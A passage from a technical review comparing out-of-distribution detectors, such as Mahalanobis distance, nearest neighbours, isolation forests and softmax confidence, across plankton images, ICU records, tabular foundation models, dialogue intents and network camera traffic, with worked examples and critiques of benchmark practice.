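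The images come from Daya Bay in southern China, and the 92 original categories are divided by their use in monitoring. The classifiers were trained on 54 kinds of plankton, including jellyfish that can block the cooling-water intake of a nuclear power plant. Another 26 categories, such as larval stages and small crustaceans, serve as near-OOD inputs. The far-OOD inputs are 12 categories of bubbles, fragments and particles and, as a separate group, unrelated datasets such as CIFAR-10, house numbers and textures.

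The near-OOD plankton and the bubbles come from the same source as the familiar plankton, so a detector can't succeed just by detecting a different camera or image size. The division also separates failures that need different fixes, such as mistaking bubbles for jellyfish and missing a rare larva.

Unfamiliar inputs are usually the rare ones, but in this benchmark the familiar inputs are rare. Han and colleagues note that most raw images show noise and that valuable plankton are scarce. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images show familiar plankton. A detector that accepts 95% of them with an FPR95 of 0.10 also accepts 990 of the other 9,900 images, so only about 9% of the images it accepts show familiar plankton. With an FPR95 of 0.01, the share rises to 49%. Han and colleagues therefore also report both versions of FPR95 and the false acceptances at a threshold that keeps 99% of familiar plankton.

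Han and colleagues trained several designs of residual network, densely connected networks and a vision transformer, all from scratch. For each detector, they report the result on the network where it performed best. This is fair if a user can also test every network on suitable outliers, but it favors detectors that do well on one network and badly on the rest. The residual networks they list had nearly equal accuracy, from 94.9% to 95.4%, and the 18-layer network was slightly more accurate than the 152-layer one.

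### Detectors that have dropped out

The 22 methods include Mahalanobis distance, its relative version and nearest neighbours, but no one-class SVM and no isolation forest. The six comparisons differ a good deal in which of the classical detectors they cover:

| Study | Year | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | One-class SVM | Isolation forest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roady and colleagues | 2019 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
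| Shafaei and colleagues | 2019 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Bahri and colleagues | 2021 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kuan and Mueller | 2022 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Han and colleagues | 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Shah | 2026 | No | No | No | No |

The omission of isolation forests is easy to defend. They came last in both studies that included them, and a deep isolation forest also did badly in Wagner and colleagues' 2025 tests on medical images.

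The evidence against one-class SVMs is weaker. They did worse than nearest neighbours on the small networks tested in 2021, but in 2019 they were second only to ODIN on networks trained with background images. Both experiments fitted a single boundary around all the classes. Han and colleagues describe earlier plankton research that reduced the features with PCA and fitted a separate SVM to each species, but none of the six comparisons tested that version.

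## Comparisons on tabular, text and sensor data

Classical detectors that do badly on raw pixels may do well on tables, because a single pixel means little by itself, while a column is already a measurement that somebody chose to record. Suppose the fishing boat keeps a table of its catch, with each fish's length, weight, depth and type of net. A detector can work directly on these columns, without a neural network to extract features first.

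### Scales, types and single extreme values

Distances in tabular data depend on the units of each column. If two cod differ by 50 millimetres in length and 1 kilogram in weight, the Euclidean distance between them is almost exactly 50, so weight hardly counts. With length in metres, weight would account for nearly all of the distance. One-class SVMs, nearest-neighbour rules and plain class means all depend on the choice of units, but isolation forests and Mahalanobis distance don't. Feng and Pasquali list the same robustness to units as an advantage of random forests. Categories such as the type of net have no natural distance between them. Giving each type its own 0-or-1 column puts any two types √2 apart, however similar the nets are.

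When columns have different units, they are usually rescaled by subtracting each column's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Röchner, Klüttermann and colleagues (2025), in *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection*, warn that this can hide anomalies. Suppose 99 training fish have a mean weight of 3 kilograms and a standard deviation of 1, and a hundredth is recorded as 1,003 kilograms because of a typing error. The column's standard deviation becomes about 99.5. A new fish of 23 kilograms then gets a rescaled weight of 0.10 and an ordinary 3-kilogram fish gets −0.10, so they are only 0.20 apart. Rescaling with the median and the median absolute deviation instead would give the 23-kilogram fish a value of about 30.

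A row can also be abnormal in only one column, like the fish with the typing error. Distance rules catch such a row if the value is extreme enough to dominate the total distance. An isolation forest may miss it if there are many columns. The ECOD detector suits this case better. Fu and Fan (2025) describe it in *UniOD* as using tail probabilities to highlight rows that are extreme in one or more columns. ECOD is weaker at detecting odd combinations of fairly ordinary values, such as a fish that is rather long and rather light.

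### Intensive-care patients

In *Trust Issues*, an early test of uncertainty scores on tabular data, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) trained classifiers on records from the first 48 hours of intensive care to predict whether a patient would die in hospital. They used 21,139 stays from MIMIC-III, a database from one Boston hospital, and 38,072 from eICU, which covers hospitals across the United States. They computed six statistics for each of 14 measurements, such as heart rate and blood pH, over seven time windows, giving 588 columns. The only classes are survival and death, so no patient can belong to a new class, and every unfamiliar patient is a case of covariate shift.

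They made unfamiliar patients in three ways:

- **Corrupted values.** They multiplied one random column by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 throughout the test set, and repeated this for 100 columns.
- **Missing groups.** They removed a group from the training data, such as newborns, women or elective admissions, and tested on it.
- **Another source.** They trained on one database and tested on the other.

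Ulmer and colleagues compared neural uncertainty scores with two density-type detectors fitted to the input columns. The uncertainty scores included MSP, entropy and the disagreement within several kinds of ensemble. The detectors were an autoencoder, scored by its reconstruction error, and probabilistic PCA, which fits a Gaussian along the main directions of the data.

On corrupted values, most uncertainty scores got worse as the multiplier rose, and ended far below chance. This decline fits the theorem of Hein and colleagues, since a huge value in one column puts the patient's record far from the border between the classes. The two density-type detectors did not decline, nor did two unusual types of network, though one of those networks predicted death poorly. The density-type detectors were also best at telling the two databases apart.

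Nearly every method failed on the missing groups, including the density-type detectors. Newborns were the only clear exception in MIMIC-III. Elective admissions in eICU differed significantly from other patients on 81% of the columns, but were scattered among those patients in a two-dimensional plot. Statistical significance is a weak guide to how well a group can be separated from the rest. With about 4,600 elective patients and 22,000 others, a shift of 0.04 standard deviations is significant, but a column with that shift has an AUROC of only 0.51.

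Whether a missed alarm matters depends on how accurate the classifier is on the unfamiliar inputs. Models trained without newborns predicted newborn deaths at or below chance, so a warning would have been valuable. Models trained on one database predicted deaths about as well in the other, so an alarm there would mostly have flagged patients whose predictions were still sound.

### Both families on the same patients

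Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023), in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, repeated these tests with newer data and 24 detectors. The table gives AUROCs for some of the detectors. "Plain" is an ordinary feed-forward network, and the transformer can relate the input columns to one another. In the last two columns of the table, the familiar patients are those first admitted to a heart unit (MIMIC-IV) and Caucasian patients (eICU).

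| Detector | Works on | One eICU column × 10 | One eICU column × 1,000 | MIMIC-IV; eICU | Heart unit; other units | Caucasian; other groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autoencoder | Columns | 0.805 | 0.900 | 0.998 | 0.794 | 0.551 |
| LOF | Columns | 0.844 | 0.905 | 0.992 | 0.735 | 0.560 |
| MSP | Plain network | 0.405 | 0.142 | 0.134 | 0.660 | 0.471 |
| Nearest neighbours | Plain network | 0.603 | 0.709 | 0.654 | 0.733 | 0.534 |
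| Mahalanobis | Plain network | 0.685 | 0.892 | 0.989 | 0.680 | 0.568 |
| MSP | Transformer | 0.509 | 0.713 | 0.661 | 0.776 | 0.484 |
| Nearest neighbours | Transformer | 0.573 | 0.865 | 0.920 | 0.786 | 0.558 |
| Mahalanobis | Transformer | 0.599 | 0.875 | 0.942 | 0.778 | 0.585 |

On the plain network, MSP usually rates patients from the other database as more familiar than those from the training database, with an AUROC of 0.134. Mahalanobis distance on the same network's features reaches 0.989, so the features contain information that separates the two groups, but MSP doesn't capture it. Azizmalayeri and colleagues conclude that the earlier judgment of scores computed from a trained classifier was too broad, because distance-based scores can compete with density-type detectors.

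The detectors that work on the columns have their clearest lead when the corruption is mild. A network trained to predict death may make little use of a column weakly related to death, so a moderate error there hardly changes the network's features. Even when values are multiplied by 1,000, no detector scores far above 0.90, possibly because zeros stay zero. If a fifth of the "corrupted" patients were unchanged for this reason, a perfect detector would score 0.90.

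Replacing the plain network with the transformer raises MSP from 0.142 to 0.713 on the most corrupted data, but it doesn't remove the underlying problem. In a two-dimensional example, the transformer's confidence fell with distance in some directions but rose in others.

### New classes from new sources

Predicting hospital deaths involves no new classes, but new classes can appear in many other tabular tasks. *CCD* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors with tabular foundation models such as TabPFN. These pretrained networks take a set of labelled rows, called the context, as part of their input and classify new rows without further training.

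Wu and colleagues' tests separate new classes from new sources, two kinds of novelty that most benchmarks mix. Suppose the context holds cod and haddock from ten boats. A detector should accept a cod from an eleventh boat, even if it looks odd because that boat fishes deeper, but should flag a mackerel from the same boat. Wu and colleagues assembled 14 tables whose rows belong to sources such as people, courses or periods of time. They left one small class out of each context to serve as the unknown, and took every test row from a new source.

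The table gives average AUROCs for new sources and for a version where the familiar test rows come from sources already in the context. The rank is out of 17 detectors.

| Detector | New sources | Known sources | Average rank | Worst table | Tables won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 0.566 | 0.676 | 10.9 | 0.131 | 2 |
| Energy | 0.580 | 0.677 | 9.6 | 0.126 | 1 |
| Nearest neighbours, columns | 0.742 | 0.786 | 7.5 | 0.485 | 1 |
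| Nearest neighbours, embeddings | 0.675 | 0.838 | 8.4 | 0.187 | 0 |
| Mahalanobis, columns | 0.712 | 0.738 | 9.5 | 0.465 | 1 |
| Mahalanobis, embeddings | 0.736 | 0.856 | 7.0 | 0.506 | 0 |
| Isolation forest | 0.705 | 0.713 | 10.1 | 0.414 | 1 |
| One-class SVM | 0.696 | 0.694 | 10.9 | 0.455 | 0 |
| LOF | 0.665 | 0.740 | 10.2 | 0.313 | 0 |
| ECOD | 0.631 | 0.625 | 12.4 | 0.402 | 0 |
| CCD | 0.818 | 0.865 | 3.6 | 0.488 | 4 |

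Distances between the model's embeddings look clearly better than distances between columns when the sources are known, but this advantage disappears with new sources. The isolation forest and the one-class SVM score lower with known sources but hardly change with new ones. ECOD has the lowest average of the classical detectors, which suggests that a new class seldom produces extreme values in individual columns.

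To explain why a new source lowers confidence, Wu and colleagues analyse a simplified model:

p(y | x) = (απ_y + Σ_i β_i · 1[y_i = y]) / (α + Σ_i β_i)

Here π_y is the share of class y expected in advance, α is the weight given to that expectation, and β_i shrinks as context row i gets further from x. Suppose there are two classes with π = 0.5, α = 1 and ten context rows, all labelled cod. If each row has β = 0.9, the probability of cod is 9.5/10, or 0.95. If the input is so far away that each β is 0.001, the probability falls to 0.505. Confidence therefore falls with distance from the context, whatever the class, whereas in a ReLU network it rises.

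Real models only partly follow this pattern. On a table of gestures, TabPFN's median confidence was 0.98 for known gestures by familiar people, 0.51 for known gestures by new people and 0.76 for the unknown gesture. MSP therefore had an AUROC of only 0.177, while a distance between columns reached 0.867. On three other tables, confidence rose with distance from the context, which the simplified model can't explain.

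The CCD method uses both kinds of evidence. It leaves some sources out of the context, scores their rows using the rest, and so learns what familiar classes from new sources look like. A new row's distances and confidence are then judged against those scores:

s = (v + a·u) / (1 + a)

where v combines three distances, u is high when confidence is low, and a is the share of context rows that the model still labels with more than 90% confidence when their own source is missing. Suppose a row has an unusual distance, v = 2, but high confidence, u = −1. With a = 0.8 it scores 0.67, and with a = 0.1 it scores 1.73, because confidence then counts for little.

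CCD beats the neighbour rule by 0.076. Without the confidence term, its average falls from 0.818 to 0.784, so most of the gain comes from the distances. Wu and colleagues designed both the method and the benchmark, and CCD does no better than chance on its worst table. Their practical lesson still applies to any detector. A threshold set on fish from the ten known boats will probably cause too many false alarms on the eleventh, and leaving out one boat at a time gives a fairer estimate of the false-alarm rate.

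### What an average over tables hides

Röchner and colleagues object to ranking detectors by their average performance over many dissimilar datasets. To illustrate this, they built a deliberately crude detector that scores each row by the share of its values that fall below the 5% or above the 95% quantile of their column in the training data. On ADBench, a widely used collection of anomaly datasets, this detector had the second-best average rank of five methods, slightly ahead of a one-class SVM and Deep SVDD, although the differences weren't statistically significant.

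The rule can't detect a point in the middle of a ring of normal data, because each of its coordinates is ordinary. It is also bad at finding a single extreme value, because it counts a weight of 1,003 kilograms the same as one just above the limit. In a table with ten columns, an ordinary row has on average one column outside the limits, while a row with an absurd weight has an average of 1.9.

Röchner and colleagues propose comparing detectors within groups of similar applications. ADBench's results give some support for this, because LOF ranks low overall but beats the other methods on local anomalies, which are rows that are unusual only compared with their neighbours.

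The 14 tables of Wu and colleagues also support the objection. MSP trails the neighbour rule on the columns by 0.176 on average, but nearly all of that gap comes from four tables, where MSP scored between 0.13 and 0.24. The neighbour rule scored between 0.84 and 0.87 on three of those four. On the other ten tables, both detectors average roughly 0.70 to 0.74, working back from the published averages. Average rank also hides differences between tables, since MSP and the one-class SVM tie at 10.9 even though MSP alone ranks first on two tables and the SVM on none. In the medical results, MSP on the transformer similarly beats LOF on patients from other care units but loses to it by 0.33 on patients from another database.

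An average is useful to a designer who doesn't know which case the detector will face. A score that can fall to 0.13 is a bad choice for an unknown table, even if it does well on most. Grouping results by type of anomaly helps only if the designer can tell the type in advance, and unfamiliar inputs are by definition unseen. Properties of the familiar data are easier to check. In Wu and colleagues' development tests, the quantity a correlated at 0.78 with the AUROC of MSP, so a designer can estimate from familiar rows alone whether confidence is likely to work.

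### Unknown user requests

A voice assistant sorts requests into intents, such as booking a table or playing music, and must detect when a request fits none of them. Lin and Xu (2020), in *A Post-processing Method for Detecting Unknown Intent of Dialogue System*, compared softmax thresholds with LOF on the hidden features of the same classifier. They used three datasets: SNIPS, with 7 voice-assistant intents; ATIS, with 18 kinds of flight enquiry; and SwDA, telephone conversations labelled with 42 kinds of utterance. They treated about 25%, 50% or 75% of the classes as known.

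The simplest detector rejects a request if its MSP is below 0.5. A stricter one sets a threshold for each class c:

t_c = max(0.5, μ_c − 2σ_c)

where μ_c and σ_c are the mean and standard deviation of the probability that examples of class c get for their own class. With a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.03, the threshold is 0.91. Lin and Xu also softened the probabilities with temperature scaling, choosing the temperature on known intents only. The table gives the F1 score for the unknown class with 25%, 50% and 75% of classes known.

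| Detector | SNIPS | ATIS | SwDA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP, threshold 0.5 | –, 0.06, 0.08 | 0.08, 0.15, 0.17 | 0.19, 0.18, 0.08 |
| MSP, threshold per class | 0.73, 0.66, 0.62 | 0.64, 0.63, 0.40 | 0.24, 0.19, 0.08 |
| The same, with temperature scaling | 0.79, 0.71, 0.67 | 0.67, 0.66, 0.41 | 0.28, 0.21, 0.08 |
| LOF on hidden features | 0.76, 0.69, 0.66 | 0.67, 0.62, 0.39 | 0.21, 0.13, 0.05 |
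| Temperature-scaled MSP and LOF combined | 0.80, 0.73, 0.71 | 0.71, 0.67, 0.42 | 0.21, 0.18, 0.08 |

On SNIPS and ATIS, most of the failure of softmax confidence (MSP) in the first row comes from the threshold, so comparing only that row with LOF understates how well MSP can work on text. With about half of the SNIPS intents known, changing the threshold alone raises the F1 score from 0.06 to 0.66, and temperature scaling then puts MSP slightly ahead of LOF. The missing SNIPS figure is probably due to the number of known classes. A quarter of seven intents is about two, and with two classes the top probability can't fall below 0.5, so the detector never rejects anything.

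Combining the two scores improved results on SNIPS and ATIS by up to 0.04, but mostly worsened them on SwDA, where LOF was weak. With all classes known, the SwDA classifier labelled only 77% of utterances correctly, compared with at least 97% on the other two datasets. Human labellers agreed with one another on only 84% of SwDA labels.

Nearly all the scores fall as more intents become known. Lin and Xu attribute this to growing overlap in meaning between known and unknown requests, but F1 also falls as unknown requests become rarer. On balanced data like SNIPS, a detector that always catches 80% of unknown requests and falsely flags 10% of known ones has an F1 score of 0.87 with two of the seven intents known and 0.78 with five known. Lin and Xu's results come from small networks that predate today's language models, so the gap between MSP and LOF may be different now.

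### Unseen cameras on a network

Chaudhary and Maiti (2025), in *Flow-Based Detection and Identification of Zero-Day IoT Cameras*, turned network traffic into a table to detect hidden internet-connected cameras of models the network's administrator had never seen. They summarised each exchange of packets in numerical columns, excluding addresses and port numbers, and kept ten of the columns. The familiar data came from applications including Zoom, Skype and YouTube, and the unfamiliar data from 11 cameras.

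They compared four one-class detectors and reported two sets of accuracies for detectors trained without camera traffic. The last column shows the share of training traffic that each detector's settings allow it to flag.

| Detector | Overall accuracy | Mean accuracy, all 11 cameras new | Share allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-class SVM | 0.932 | 0.600 | 0.1% |
| One-class SVM, stochastic training | 0.966 | 0.671 | 3% |
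| Isolation forest | 0.787 | 0.628 | 10% |
| Deep SVDD | 0.922 | 0.745 | 5% |

The study has no softmax or entropy baseline, so it can't show whether a separate detector was needed. Chaudhary and Maiti could have included such a baseline, because they also trained seven ordinary classifiers to tell known cameras apart.

The accuracies are hard to interpret. The data contain 119,932 camera exchanges, and the tenth of the other traffic kept for testing comes to about 8,100 exchanges. If the overall test used all of these, a detector that flagged everything would have an accuracy of 0.937, higher than three of the four detectors. The isolation forest's result is more informative, because it came last even though its settings allow the most alarms, which would raise accuracy on such a test.

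The one-class SVM's settings may also have worsened its results. Its kernel used γ = 0.999. If the ten columns were standardised and independent, two typical exchanges would have a similarity of only about 2 × 10⁻⁹, so the SVM would mostly memorise its training data. Its mean accuracy on the training traffic was only 0.86, although its ν setting should have limited misclassifications in that traffic to 0.1%. Rounding errors may explain this, since they can push points lying exactly on the boundary outside it.

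The ten columns held enough information to separate the two kinds of traffic, since a classifier trained on labelled examples of both did so almost perfectly, much as Garrepalli's oracle did with image features. But Chaudhary and Maiti used that same classifier to choose the columns, and its examples included all 11 cameras. The one-class detectors therefore worked with columns already known to distinguish these cameras from ordinary traffic, and a truly new camera model might differ in the discarded columns instead.
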